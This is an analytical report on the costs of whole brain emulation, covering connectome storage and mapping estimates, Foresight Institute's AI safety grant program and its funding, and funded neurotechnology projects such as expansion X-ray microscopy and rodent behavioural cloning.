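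The 1.7 zettabytes would fill 1.7 billion one-terabyte laptops. Other estimates are similar. Google Research expects a human connectome to require as much as a zettabyte, and *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* gives about two. Small changes in the assumptions can explain these differences. At the 2008 roadmap's resolution of 5×5×50 nanometres, with one byte for each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel), the total is about one zettabyte. Applying Berger's rate to Dalrymple's volume of 1,400 cubic centimetres for the whole central nervous system gives two zettabytes.

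Published estimates of storage costs differ far more. Collins and colleagues estimated $2.3 billion for uncompressed images of a human brain, which is more than the lower end of the hi-fi budget. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) puts the cost of keeping one mouse brain's raw images in the cloud at more than $1 billion, or over $2.4 trillion when scaled up to a human brain.

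Payne's figure of $1 billion probably includes years of storage fees. Schons gives about 500 petabytes for a mouse brain, and storing that much at two cents per gigabyte each month would cost $1 billion over about eight years. Collins and colleagues gave $940,000 for a mouse. That would pay for 500 petabytes only at less than $2 per terabyte, much less than hard disks cost, so they were probably assuming a smaller set of images.

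If software could compress the images tenfold without losing the thinnest axons, the total for a human brain would fall to 170 exabytes (an exabyte is a thousand petabytes), and the cost would fall from $2.3 billion to $230 million. Hundredfold compression would reduce the total to 17 exabytes.

Coarser imaging would also reduce storage costs, within limits. *On human nanoscale synaptome* describes a scan of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with pixels 4 nanometres wide and 26,500 slices, which makes each slice about 38 nanometres thick. With 20-nanometre cubic voxels, the data would take up about 13 times less space, and with 30-nanometre voxels about 44 times less. But Collins and colleagues say that voxels can be no larger than a few tens of nanometres for software to follow fine fibres. At 30 nanometres, the thinnest axons would be less than two voxels wide. A project that saved money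 on storage this way could easily spend more on correcting the tracing.

Recording proteins as well as shapes would raise the total again. *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*, which reports work by E11 Bio and its collaborators, describes a dataset with 23 separate channels for cell labels and synaptic markers. Storing that many channels at full resolution in a human project would add more to the total than 20-nanometre voxels would save.

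Payne expects laboratories to process the images as they arrive and keep something more compact. Berger's sample contained around 150 million synapses, so a whole brain of the same density would have 180 trillion. A wiring diagram listing them at 100 bytes each would take up 18 petabytes, about a hundred-thousandth of the space the images need.

The drawback is that a laboratory can't retrace deleted images or check them for a detail that later turns out to matter. This is a serious risk for emulation in particular because, as Zanichelli complained in 2023, there is no good theory of which details matter.

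Even with unlimited storage, researchers would still have to turn the images into a map. Berger's team obtained its sample in 2014 and imaged it within a year, but did not release the reconstruction until 2021.

### What a mouse connectome costs

The hi-fi group's $30–400 million for a mouse can be checked against the Wellcome Trust's 2023 estimate. Payne breaks that estimate down by step:

- **Imaging:** $300 million over five years.
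- **Registration and segmentation,** in which software lines up the images and traces the cells: $400 million a year for two years.
- **Proofreading,** in which people correct the tracing: $7–21 billion.

The total is about $8–22 billion, at least 20 times the hi-fi group's highest figure. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that the proofreading would take roughly 100,000 person-years with today's technology. The proofreading cost therefore works out at $70,000–210,000 per person-year, which is plausible for trained staff and their overheads.

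Even if proofreading cost nothing, Wellcome's other two steps, imaging and segmentation, would still cost $1.1 billion, nearly three times the group's maximum. The group's range is possible only if those steps become much cheaper too.

Payne expects expansion microscopy with light sheets to match electron microscopy at a tenth of the cost, and more efficient software to cut the cost of segmentation by a factor of 10 to 100. Imaging would then cost $30 million and segmentation $8–80 million. If almost no proofreading were needed, the total would be roughly $40–110 million. This is consistent with E11 Bio's target of a complete mouse connectome in five years for $100 million, which Balwit reports in *Barcoding Brains*.

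PRISM, E11 Bio's method for reducing the proofreading, is a form of the barcoding that the winning group of 2023 had wanted to survey. Harmless viruses carry genetic instructions for protein tags into the brain, and each neuron makes a random subset of the tags. Researchers expand the tissue and stain it with fluorescent antibodies, a few at a time, to see which tags each neuron has. Software can use the tags to connect pieces of an axon even across a gap.

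Eighteen tags give 262,144 possible combinations, so about 270 of a mouse's 70 million neurons would share each one on average. Sharing a combination matters little when the neurons are far apart, but axons are long and run past one another. E11 Bio hopes to reach millions or billions of combinations.

The results so far are promising but very small in scale. *Combinatorial protein barcodes* reports an eightfold improvement in how accurately software traced labelled neurons in a piece of mouse hippocampus. If that cut the manual work eightfold, the proofreading in Wellcome's estimate would still cost $0.9–2.6 billion. The piece measured about 0.01 cubic millimetres, and a mouse brain is 50,000 times larger. Payne planned to increase the imaged volume roughly tenfold each year, and at that rate it would take nearly five years to get from a piece this size to a whole mouse brain.

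E11 Bio's target is also a goal set by people raising money for their own method, and three of its staff attended the 2024 workshop, so the target can't independently confirm the workshop's figures.

The cost of the fruit fly connectome supports the higher estimates. Balwit writes that it came to more than $40 million for about 140,000 neurons. At the same price per neuron, a mouse connectome would cost $20 billion, near the top of Wellcome's range. At the same price per unit of volume, it would cost $260 billion, since Payne puts a mouse brain at about 6,500 times the size of a fly's. Wellcome's estimate may therefore already allow for considerable progress since the fly connectome.

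The best example in a mammal is MICrONS, an American programme that mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. The New York Times (2025) reports that the government began it in 2016 as a $100 million effort. According to E11 Bio (2025), comprehensively tracing only about 1,500 neurons took over a million manual corrections. That is about 670 corrections per neuron, and at that rate a whole mouse brain would need 47 billion. The true number might be lower, since separating two neurons that the software had merged repairs both. E11 Bio concludes that mapping a mouse connectome this way would cost tens of billions of dollars.

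Dividing each total by the volume of tissue makes it easier to compare these figures with the workshop's:

| Project or estimate | Tissue | Total cost | Cost per cubic millimetre |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICrONS | 1 mm³ of mouse cortex | $100 million | $100 million |
| Wellcome | Mouse brain | $8–22 billion | $16–44 million |
| Hi-fi group | Mouse brain | $30–400 million | $60,000–800,000 |
| E11 Bio's target | Mouse brain | $100 million | $200,000 |
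| E11 Bio's lowest hope for later mice | Mouse brain | $10 million | $20,000 |
| Hi-fi human emulation | Human brain | $2–4 billion | $1,700–3,300 |

The MICrONS figure is the least comparable, because its budget also paid for new methods and extensive neuroscience research. Payne mentions $10 million as a possible price for a mouse connectome once somebody has paid for the development and the microscopes. Even at that price per cubic millimetre, a human connectome would cost $24 billion, six to twelve times the workshop's estimate for an entire emulation.

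The hi-fi group expected mouse data within two to five years, while Wellcome recommended a whole mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years. The early end of the group's range has passed. The complete map researchers published in September 2026 covers a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons. Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* says seven electron microscopes ran for a year to image it.

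BetaNews quotes Viren Jain of Google Research as saying in 2024 that mapping a human brain with current technology might take billions of dollars and hundreds of years. The workshop's budget is in the same range, but its ten-year estimate depends on technology that does not exist yet. That technology may come quickly. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* cites an older estimate of ten million years, though such estimates depend heavily on the number of microscopes assumed. Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, argue that AI will drive much of the further progress in mapping brains, as the workshop's participants also expected. AI could therefore shorten these times, mainly by speeding up tracing, which is already mostly automated, but it would not make a microscope scan tissue ten times faster.

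### Costs the estimates leave out

The hi-fi estimate is supposed to cover function and efficient running as well as the connectome. But Rao doesn't price them separately, and the comparison with mouse projects suggests that $2–4 billion may not cover even the connectome.

Structure-to-function translation is the most important missing item. Rao lists it as a bottleneck and includes it in the ten years of research. The proposed solution, like Dalrymple's in 2023, was to train an artificial network on neurons that researchers had mapped and whose activity they had recorded.

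MICrONS shows how much work such data can take. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* describes how researchers recorded the activity of 76,000 cells while a mouse watched video clips, then mapped 523 million connections in the same tissue, a small part of the mouse brain. NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception* says the findings took more than 150 scientists over seven years. Nobody knows how many samples a human emulation would need, but 20 at the original price of $100 million each would cost $2 billion.

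Recording should get cheaper, as should mapping, but some difficulties of recording from human neurons can't be solved with money. Researchers can't record tens of thousands of cells in a healthy volunteer and then remove that piece of brain, so they would have to rely on organoids and tissue from surgery, or assume that what a network learns from mice also holds for people.

The table also gives no price for validation. Rao lists it as a bottleneck for lo-fi emulation but not for hi-fi, although Koene had again urged the workshop to test methods against known answers. He wanted models specific enough to reproduce a particular animal's memory. A fair test of that requires several animals. Ten mouse connectomes would cost between $300 million and $4 billion at the hi-fi group's prices, so testing the method in mice could use up the whole human budget. They would cost $100 million at E11 Bio's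 lowest price, and this saving is one of the better arguments for making mouse connectomes cheap before attempting a human one.

The hi-fi group also named virtual environments as a key area, but Rao gives no cost for building them. Hardware could cost more. The forum estimate made after the 2023 workshop put it at about $3 billion for one emulation, which would leave little or nothing for the scan. Rao also makes no allowance for a failed first attempt, which would require another donor and another scan.

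The lo-fi estimates omit less biology but depend on equipment that has not been invented yet. Rao lists the need for more scalable ways to acquire data among the bottlenecks, and a human model trained on the activity of many individual neurons would need something like the high-bandwidth BCI in the table. The enhancement group estimated that such a device would cost over $1 billion and take more than five years. Juan Benet of Protocol Labs, who wanted a research programme on the scale of Apollo or the Manhattan Project, told the workshop only that transformative BCIs would arrive within three decades. A lo-fi project that has to wait for such a device can finish a human model in seven years only if the device arrives early enough to leave time for recording and training.

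## The grant program from August 2023 and the planned prizes

In August 2023, three months after the Oxfordshire workshop, Duettmann announced a grant program for AI safety. The Foresight Institute expected to give $1–1.2 million a year to projects that could make a significant difference if AGI came soon. It chose three areas that it thought other funders might be neglecting: neurotechnology (including emulation and brain-computer interfaces), computer security and cryptography to protect AI systems, and research on how multiple AIs could interact without colluding or deceiving people.

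Foresight Institute's *Exciting announcement launching our grant for underexplored approaches to AI safety* asked applicants for a short summary, a budget and two references, and asked readers for more money. The program also offered to pay for work on why an area might not be worth funding. That was a good idea for emulation because people had been arguing since 2011 about whether the research would do more harm than good. The January 2025 call for proposals did not repeat the offer.

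### The first round and the Manifund appeal

The first round gave $440,000 to 10 projects. Foresight Institute thought those projects could have made good use of $2.4 million. It also turned down 12 applications it considered worth supporting, which requested a total of between $890,000 and $3.1 million. By the institute's estimates, the program was therefore short by $2.9–5.1 million.

Foresight gave these figures in an appeal for money on Manifund, a website where donors fund public proposals, so it had a reason to describe its rejected applications as excellent. Some shortage of money is still believable, because Foresight had often given the projects it funded only the minimum they requested.

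The appeal was for anything from $5,000 to $3 million, with a goal of $1 million. Of the money raised, 80% would be spent on grants and 20% on running the program. Reaching the goal would have provided $800,000 for grants, slightly less than the minimum the 12 unfunded applicants needed in total. It is unclear whether the appeal raised anything.

Foresight said the program might fail because the projects turned out worse than expected, or because the three areas turned out not to matter, in which case even successful projects would do little for safety. The second risk is more serious for emulation, because a project can greatly improve brain scanning without making AI any safer.

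### Donors and the growth of the program

At the time of the appeal, the program depended on one recurring donation of about $1 million a year from a donor Foresight did not name. In 2024, Foresight received a single gift of cryptocurrency worth $4.49 million, according to its tax return, which is reproduced in Siviq's *The Foresight Institute*. That gift accounts for most of the rise in Foresight's income from $3.6 million in 2023 to $9.4 million in 2024, as reported in ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute*.

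The audited accounts from Foresight Institute (2026) show that donors designated almost all of the year's cryptocurrency donations for AI safety and an endowment. At the end of 2024, Foresight held $1.4 million for AI safety and $2.0 million in its "WBE Endowment". The tax return lists the endowment at $2.4 million and doesn't explain the difference. If Foresight spent 5% of the endowment each year, it would have about $100,000 for grants, enough for two projects the size of those in the first round.

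In late 2024 the program reportedly grew to $1.5–2 million a year and added a fourth area, automating research and forecasting. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* (2025), issued in January, advertised $4.5–5.5 million a year. That was more than three times both the $1.47 million Foresight paid in grants of all kinds in 2024 and the amount it held for AI safety at the end of that year.

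Foresight therefore had to raise most of the 2025 money during the year, and it is unclear whether it did. In a call for proposals due that June, Foresight wrote that it would continue to give about $5 million a year. But its latest posted accounts are for 2024, when its grants came to less than a third of that amount.

The program's announced budget fell again in 2026. Granted AI, a grants directory that copied Foresight's announcement, lists a total of about $3 million a year for seven areas, which now include longevity and molecular nanotechnology. The announcement names Protocol Labs, Gigafund, 100 Plus Capital and unnamed private funders as supporters. Protocol Labs had also helped pay for the 2024 workshop, and Foresight lists Sonia Arrison of 100 Plus Capital among the people who oversee it.

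### How the aim changed

Foresight renamed the neurotechnology area several times:

| Call | Money per year, all areas | Name or description of the neurotechnology area |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $1–1.2 million | Neurotechnology, BCIs, emulation and lo-fi uploading, to produce software minds aligned with humans |
| January 2025 | $4.5–5.5 million | Neurotech to Integrate with or Compete Against AGI |
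| May 2025 | $4.5–5.5 million | Neurotechnology to Enhance or Compete with AGI |
| For the June 2025 deadline | About $5 million | Neurotech for AI Safety |
| 2026 | About $3 million | AI for Neuro, Brain-Computer Interfaces & Whole Brain Emulation |

In 2023 the purpose was still to finish emulation before anyone built unaligned AGI. The January 2025 title is about how people could join AGI or keep up with it, on the assumption that it will be built. Neurotechnology for that purpose could be useful even if AGI came before emulation.

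The change was partly in emphasis. The program had included BCIs from the start, and in 2024 Rao already described the grants as supporting BCIs that would help people compete, communicate or merge with AGI. The January 2025 call still included emulations, as human-like minds that people could interpret and align.

By May the list was narrower. Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) lists lo-fi emulations, AI models matched to brain data, secure BCIs and AI designs borrowed from biology, but not hi-fi emulation. The May title, read literally, suggests that Foresight wanted to enhance AGI, but the description is about making AI easier to interpret and people more capable. The call for the June deadline listed the same four kinds of work and set a much higher bar for anything else.

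For the September deadline, the Foresight Institute said it aimed to make AI safer with ideas from the brain and to help people "remain relevant" alongside AI. It hoped the research would stop AI from developing alien ways of reasoning that nobody could inspect.

This plan is more modest than the one discussed in Oxfordshire, and more of it could be finished in time. But it loses the main attraction of emulation, which is starting from a person's values. An ordinary AI trained to match brain activity doesn't start with those values, so its safety depends on whether the training transfers anything that matters.

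Whole brain emulation returned to the title in 2026, with the requirement that projects use AI as their main tool. Foresight now says it cares about the area because work on it could improve humanity's defensive position as AI advances.

The 2026 grants also come with free offices, events and computers at hubs that Foresight planned to open in San Francisco and Berlin on 1 April. Its staff page lists a manager for the Berlin hub. Foresight strongly prefers applicants who will use the hubs and offers money alone only in exceptional cases. This arrangement suits people who build models from existing data much better than people who scan brains. A typical grant is $10,000–100,000, while one of the cheaper electron microscopes that could map a mouse brain costs about $500,000.

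### How Foresight chooses projects

Under the January 2025 rules, Foresight checked whether applications fitted one of its areas, then sent the ones that fitted to at least three technical advisors and interviewed the applicants for 15 minutes. By May it no longer promised a particular number of advisors, and interviews had become optional. It aimed to decide within 8 to 12 weeks of each quarterly deadline and told most applicants not to expect individual feedback.

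The reviewers consider how much a project could reduce existential risk from AI, whether it can make progress before AGI arrives, how well it fits the area, and whether the team can do the work. They also favour risky ideas with a large potential benefit. Foresight excludes general alignment research, on the grounds that many other funders already concentrate on it.

Foresight gives priority to projects that can show concrete results within one to three years. That is sensible if AGI is near, but the 2024 workshop expected hi-fi emulation to take about ten years. Foresight can still fund part of that work, such as a faster way to image tissue. That part helps with AI safety only if somebody completes the rest in time, so the requirement is much less strict than it looks.

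None of the published criteria directly covers whether a project could also help the developers of unsafe AI. A reviewer might consider this when judging the project's effect on existential risk. Given the long argument over emulation's side effects, the institute would do better to ask every neurotechnology applicant about it.

Successful applicants have to disclose any connections to Foresight, and in a field this small they will often have some. Mitelut, Logan Collins and Roman Bauer presented their funded projects at the 2024 workshop, and Collins and Bauer had also spoken at the 2023 one. Grantees report their progress twice a year, and Foresight may pay for large projects in stages as they meet milestones. Foresight covers overheads of up to 10% of direct research costs, which may be too little for some university laboratories.

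### How much went to neurotechnology

Foresight has not published how much it has granted in each area. Its 2024 accounts give a single figure, $1.52 million, for the whole AI safety program, and its neurotechnology web page lists past projects without grant amounts.

The tax return allows a rough guess. Among the American organisations that received research grants in 2024, three have a visible connection to the field:

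- The University of Pennsylvania received $100,000, and Foresight lists it among its past neurotechnology grantees.
- Neurotrust received $50,000. P.K. Douglas of Neurotrust AI spoke at the 2024 workshop.
- The Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies received $50,000. One of its researchers belonged to the workshop's prosocial group.

The three grants came to $200,000. If all three were for neurotechnology, the field received about 14% of everything Foresight gave that year. The real share could easily be higher, because Foresight sent another $596,000 abroad to recipients that Siviq's copy does not name, and its past neurotechnology grantees include researchers at University College London, the University of Surrey and the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology. The share could also be lower, since the Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies might have received its grant for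 work on interacting AIs.

### The $20 million proposal and the mouse prize

Rao's 2024 report announced two further plans. The first was a proposed $20 million program of fast grants and a grand prize for achieving whole brain emulation. Foresight wanted groups to try many approaches at once, including lo-fi ones, and was looking for donors and advisors. The second was a $1 million prize for a lo-fi emulation of a mouse brain. Foresight said it "will be launching" this prize, with the rules and advisory board to come in the following months.

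Foresight does not appear to have launched either prize. Its 2024 tax return mentions the Feynman Prizes for nanotechnology and the Norm Hardy Prize for computer security, but no prize for emulation, and the accounts show only $32,520 spent on awards. The accounts also list $422,000 that donors had set aside for the Feynman Prizes, but nothing for a mouse prize.

This doesn't settle the matter, because a sponsor could have promised prize money without handing it over. In November 2024, *Neurons to Networks* (Peren, 2024) still listed prizes among the ways Foresight supported emulation. Niamh Peren co-directed the grants and was the contact for donors to both the endowment and the $20 million program, but the summary of her talk doesn't mention a launch of the prizes. The 2026 announcement offers grants, offices and computing but no emulation prize. Foresight may have dropped the plans or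 may still be looking for the money. The WBE Endowment, which Rao says should eventually support the grand prize, held about a tenth of the $20 million at the end of 2024.

A $1 million prize would probably not have produced an emulated mouse by itself. The 2024 workshop estimated that a lo-fi mouse would cost over $20 million, so a team would have had to raise more than twenty times the prize. Even at the lo-fi group's estimate of $5–10 million for mouse studies, the prize would have covered only 10–20% of the cost. It might still have attracted attention, or encouraged a laboratory that already had suitable recordings to build a model from them.

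The rules would have been valuable in themselves because, to award the money, Foresight would have had to define what counts as a copy of a particular mouse. The 2023 proposal had left this unclear.

A related prize shows how a smaller budget can work. Carboncopies runs a journal club with the Brain Preservation Foundation on reading memories from preserved brains. Four outstanding papers each receive $25,000 at an event during the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting. The papers count as steps toward a $100,000 grand prize for the first true demonstration of decoding a non-trivial memory from a static scan. The smaller awards go to work that already has funding, so nobody has to spend millions of dollars in the hope of winning.

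### The grants compared with the cost of emulation

The hi-fi estimate of $2–4 billion over ten years comes to $200–400 million a year. Even if Foresight's entire original budget of $1–1.2 million had gone to emulation, it would have been only 0.25–0.6% of that annual amount. The table compares the workshop's other estimates with the $5 million a year that Foresight advertised in 2025.

| Route | Estimated cost per year | Share that $5 million would cover |
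|---|---|---|
| Hi-fi emulation, human | $200–400 million | 1.3–2.5% |
| Lo-fi emulation, human | $140–290 million | 1.7–3.5% |
| Lo-fi emulation, macaque | $17–20 million | 25–30% |
| Lo-fi emulation, mouse | Over $5 million | Nearly all |
| Prosocial AI, first version | $1 million | All, five times over |

These shares assume that Foresight spends nothing on its other areas. If it split the money equally among all four, neurotechnology would get about $1.25 million a year, which would cover a first version of prosocial AI but only a quarter of a lo-fi mouse emulation. The kinds of work Foresight asked for in 2025 were closer to what it could afford, whether or not that was deliberate.

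In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne expect that a mouse connectome could soon cost closer to $30 million than the $1 billion once projected. Foresight's entire grant budget, at its 2025 level, would take six years to cover that. Google Research and its partners are spending an average of $6.6 million a year to map 2–3% of a mouse brain, which is more than Foresight advertised for all its areas combined.

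Larger donors could afford to fund emulation. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest based partly on guesses, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and may give $1 billion in 2026. The digest's forecasts for 2026 add up to nearly $1.8 billion, with some double counting. A high-fidelity emulation project would need 11–22% of that total every year for a decade.

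*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that investing in emulation before AGI is probably not cost-effective. Its rough estimate for a $100 million investment is a benefit of 0.3 basis points per billion dollars, which presumably means that a billion dollars would lower existential risk by 0.003 percentage points. Most of that benefit depends on a global moratorium on AI giving emulation time to mature.

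That number comes from a very simple model, and different assumptions could change it a lot. But it shows that to make a full emulation more likely, grants of this size would have to pay for early experiments that persuade a much richer funder to continue. Foresight described one of its neurotechnology grants as seed funding for a far larger project to measure how every neuron in *C. elegans* responds to its inputs.

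## What the funded projects set out to do and what they found

Foresight Institute lists eight of its past neurotechnology grants and describes what each applicant planned to do. The list doesn't include results, which have to come from the researchers. One researcher who has published results is Logan Collins, the engineer at Washington University in St. Louis who told the 2023 workshop that X-rays might image a whole human brain in about a year. Foresight gave him $20,000 to try the first step.

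### Swelling a brain and X-raying it

Collins calls his method expansion X-ray microscopy. A laboratory would carry it out in four steps:

1. Expand preserved brain tissue in a gel, as in Dalrymple's plan.
2. Stain the tissue with something that absorbs X-rays. Swollen tissue is mostly water, and without a stain the X-rays would pass through it almost unchanged.
3. Rotate the sample in the intense X-ray beam of a synchrotron. A screen behind the sample turns the X-rays that get through into visible light, and a camera photographs the resulting shadow from many angles.
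4. Combine the shadows in software to rebuild the tissue in three dimensions, much as a hospital CT scanner does, and then trace the neurons.

X-ray imaging is attractive because it could be faster. Electron and light-sheet microscopes image thin layers one after another, but X-rays of the right energy can pass through centimetres of soft tissue, so a laboratory could scan thick blocks.

Expansion microscopy needs a fast scanner because swelling tissue tenfold makes its details ten times larger but its volume a thousand times larger. Collins and colleagues calculated that the fastest light-sheet microscope they considered, at $300,000, would need about 11,000 years to image a human brain expanded 4.5-fold. Finishing in one year would take 11,000 microscopes costing $3.4 billion. They thought light-sheet microscopes might produce a human connectome in 25 to 50 years, though they were very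 unsure. They recommended exploring X-rays before anyone spent enormous sums.

### How fast the scanner would have to be

The 2023 claim was that a single beamline, one of the experimental stations around a synchrotron, could do the job in a year. Foresight Institute summarised the talk as proposing fourfold expansion and an "actual" voxel size of 300 nanometres. (The summary also gives ten seconds as the time for a whole brain, which must be a mistake.) It is not obvious whether the 300 nanometres refers to the swollen tissue or to the original brain, and the difference is large:

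**voxels per second = brain volume × expansion³ ÷ (voxel volume × seconds in a year)**

A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, and a 300-nanometre voxel has a volume of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ cubic millimetres. To scan the whole brain in a year, or 31.5 million seconds, the scanner has to record 1.4 billion voxels a second if the voxel size refers to the original brain. If it refers to the expanded tissue, there is 64 times as much volume to scan, and the rate rises to 90 billion voxels a second.

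Collins's later writing shows that the higher number is correct. Collins (2026) explains in *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* that fast X-ray scanners are typically limited to voxels of about 300 nanometres, which tenfold expansion would in theory make equivalent to 30 nanometres. In a LessWrong comment after the workshop, Collins gave 27 nanometres for elevenfold expansion, which is about 300 divided by 11.

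Fourfold expansion would therefore give voxels equivalent to 75 nanometres in the original brain, which is too coarse to follow the thinnest axons. Collins and colleagues assume that tracing needs cubic voxels smaller than 18 nanometres. Elevenfold expansion comes much closer to that size, but the scan takes 21 times as long as with fourfold expansion.

*High-resolution fast-tomography brain-imaging beamline at the Taiwan Photon Source* (Chen et al., 2021) reports scanning more than one cubic millimetre a minute at a resolution of about 300 nanometres. The table shows what a one-year scan of a human brain would require, and how long the scan would take at one cubic millimetre a minute.

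| Expansion | Voxel size in the original brain | Volume to scan per minute | Voxels per second | Time at 1 mm³ a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 nm | 2.3 mm³ | 1.4 billion | 2.3 years |
| 4-fold | 75 nm | 146 mm³ | 90 billion | 146 years |
| 11-fold | 27 nm | 3,000 mm³ | 1.9 trillion | 3,000 years |
| 20-fold | 15 nm | 18,000 mm³ | 11 trillion | 18,000 years |

Even the figures in the last column are slightly optimistic. In a worked example in the Taiwan paper, each block of 1.44 cubic millimetres takes about two minutes, or about 0.7 cubic millimetres a minute. Collins puts the limit of current systems at about 0.5 cubic millimetres a minute.

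The Taiwan beamline belongs to SYNAPSE, an Asia-Pacific consortium that wants to map a human brain within a few years. The first row of the table shows why that goal is reasonable without expansion. But 300-nanometre voxels cannot show synapses or the finest axons, so SYNAPSE's map would be much less detailed than an emulation needs.

Beamlines can improve quickly, though. One scan took over an hour when the beamline used only a narrow band of X-ray energies, and Chen and colleagues estimated that a human brain would take more than a century. They then switched to the full range of energies. This would have blackened the microscope's glass lenses within seconds, so they removed most of the high-energy X-rays with a gold-coated mirror and a silver foil. A scan then took about two minutes, which was at least 30 times faster. Elevenfold expansion would require another improvement of about 3,000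 times.

Collins's proposed solution is a bigger detector. A sample that fills a detector of width *d* and height *h* as it turns has a volume of πd²h/4. A sharp reconstruction needs more camera angles as the number of pixels across the detector, *N*, goes up. By a standard rule, it needs about πN/2 of them. If each image takes *p* seconds, then:

**scanning rate = (πd²h/4) ÷ (πNp/2) = d²h ÷ 2Np**

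Doubling the detector's width and height while keeping the pixels the same size captures eight times the volume with twice as many images, so scanning is four times as fast. This is an advantage over microscopes that scan layer by layer.

Scanning an elevenfold-expanded brain in a year, with 300-nanometre pixels and a hundred images a second, would still require a detector about 194,000 pixels, or 5.8 centimetres, wide. It would produce almost four trillion pixel readings a second. The sample has to be as wide as the detector, so the X-rays would have to pass through nearly six centimetres of stained gel and still be bright enough to form an image in a hundredth of a second.

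Collins cites a detector that covers about half a centimetre. At the same speed, one beamline with a detector of that size would take about 135 years.

### The first images

Collins tested the more basic question of whether X-rays could show anything at all in expanded brain tissue. To his knowledge, nobody had managed this before.

He hired a company, Panluminate, to expand mouse cortex about 18-fold. The company attached an enzyme to molecules throughout the tissue and added a chemical that the enzyme turns into a solid polymer. It then used a commercial kit to deposit gold on the polymer, since metal absorbs X-rays strongly. The tissue shrank during these steps to about eight times its original size.

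A laboratory X-ray microscope at the University of Texas at Austin scanned one sample from 6,001 angles, with about 100 minutes of exposure in total. The reconstruction shows cell bodies, which the expansion had enlarged from about 10 microns across to about 80. They appear only as dark gaps, because more gold had collected around them than inside them. Axons, dendrites and synapses are not visible, probably because gold had settled in so many wrong places.

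The gold had soaked only a few hundred microns into the tissue. In the scan, the tissue it did not reach is grainy, with no recognisable features, which suggests that the gold made the cells visible. But Collins scanned only one sample, so we do not know how reliably the method works.

The experiment provides little evidence about resolution. The microscope's voxels were 2.95 microns wide, equivalent to about 370 nanometres in the tissue before expansion. That is about 20 times too coarse in each direction for tracing, and slightly coarser than the Taiwan beamline can achieve with unexpanded tissue.

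Moving to a synchrotron would help with that, but the beam would destroy the gel. Collins expects to have to freeze the samples, and perhaps add chemicals that protect them from radiation. Nobody has shown that this works for expanded tissue. The gold could make the problem worse, because it heats up as it absorbs X-rays.

The stain is the more immediate problem. Collins suggests breeding mice whose cells contain a molecular tag to which the stain can attach. This would be useful for mouse connectomes, and perhaps eventually for those of non-human primates, but human donors can't be bred to carry the tag. He also suggests staining the spaces between cells before expanding the tissue, which seems the better option for emulation because it would not require genetic modification.

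Other groups are trying X-rays without expansion. DI Europe's *X-Rays Enable High-Resolution 3D Brain Mapping at PSI* reports that researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland and the Francis Crick Institute in London reached a resolution of 38 nanometres in mouse brain samples 10 microns thick. According to PSI's *X-rays bring high-resolution brain mapping within reach*, an upgrade to the synchrotron may make the method up to 100 times faster. Collins considers such methods still relatively slow, but they avoid the swollen gel and its vast extra volume, and they have already achieved a resolution that his method has reached only in theory.

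### What $10–20 million would buy

According to an excerpt from Collins, the original proposal of February 2023 priced imaging a human brain in about a year at roughly $10 million. By the 2024 workshop the figure was $10–20 million. Rao compared it with the estimate of $2–4 billion for a complete hi-fi emulation and wrote that expansion X-ray microscopy "brings cost down". This is misleading because the $10–20 million is for building a custom beamline and doesn't include preparing the tissue, storing the images, tracing the neurons or turning the map into a working model.

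Storage could cost far more than the beamline. At 27 nanometres and one byte per voxel, a scan of a human brain would take up about 59 exabytes. Collins and colleagues used a disk price of $11 per terabyte, so storage would cost $650 million. They mention software that compressed electron microscope images up to 128-fold without making them much harder to trace. If it worked equally well on X-ray images, it would reduce the cost to about $5 million.

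The price also depends on one beamline being enough. If engineers could build only the half-centimetre detector, finishing in a year would take about 135 beamlines. These would cost $1.4–2.7 billion and use up most of the hi-fi budget before neuron tracing began.

This was a good grant for $20,000 because it tested the cheapest uncertain step first and gave a clear, limited answer. Its connection to AI safety is more distant. According to Collins's application, a human connectome could help explain empathy, sociality and motivation, and so help people design AI that shares human interests. A map would help researchers look for the circuits responsible, but they would still have to work out what those circuits do. A scan with one metal stain also would not show which proteins are at each synapse, which Dalrymple thought essential for emulation.

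### Cloning a rodent's behaviour

Catalin Mitelut, of New York University and the University of Basel, wanted to find out how much of an animal a model can capture without a map of its brain. His grant was for learning models of rodent behaviour from recordings and turning them into artificial agents. In his 2024 talk he described a larger plan to also record neural activity while rodents moved freely in an open space. He would then train the kind of model used for language to predict the animal's next behaviour and neural activity.

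The approach is called behavioural cloning, and its usual weakness is that small mistakes accumulate. Suppose a clone makes ten predictions a second and each is 99% likely to be right. It has a 37% chance of getting through ten seconds without a mistake, and a 0.2% chance of getting through a minute. Some mistakes do not matter, because a clone that turns left slightly late can still behave recognisably like the original rat. Others put the clone in a situation that the real animal never faced, so the recordings do not show what the animal would do.

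Mitelut's project title refers to a "Turing test" for clones of organisms. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their conversation. The obvious version for rodents would be to show a judge the movements of an animal and its clone and ask which is which. The judge could be another AI system, which would notice patterns that people miss.

The result would depend heavily on how much the judge sees. A judge who is right 60% of the time over 20 short clips could easily be lucky, but the same score over 1,000 clips would almost certainly mean the judge can detect a real difference between the animal and its clone. As with the lo-fi mouse proposed in 2023, a fair test would also need unfamiliar situations and a comparison with the animal's littermates.

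Two other parts of the project are more relevant to AI safety. Mitelut planned to evaluate models of what the animals value, but values are hard to infer from behaviour, a familiar problem in alignment. A rat that stays near a wall may be afraid of open spaces or may have found food there before, and you can't tell which from its path alone. He also planned to study adversarial attacks, which are inputs chosen to make a model go wrong. An attack that changed the clone's behaviour but would not affect the animal would reveal a difference between them that ordinary recordings might never show. Methods that worked on rats might help people test models of human preferences, even if nobody ever emulated a rat.

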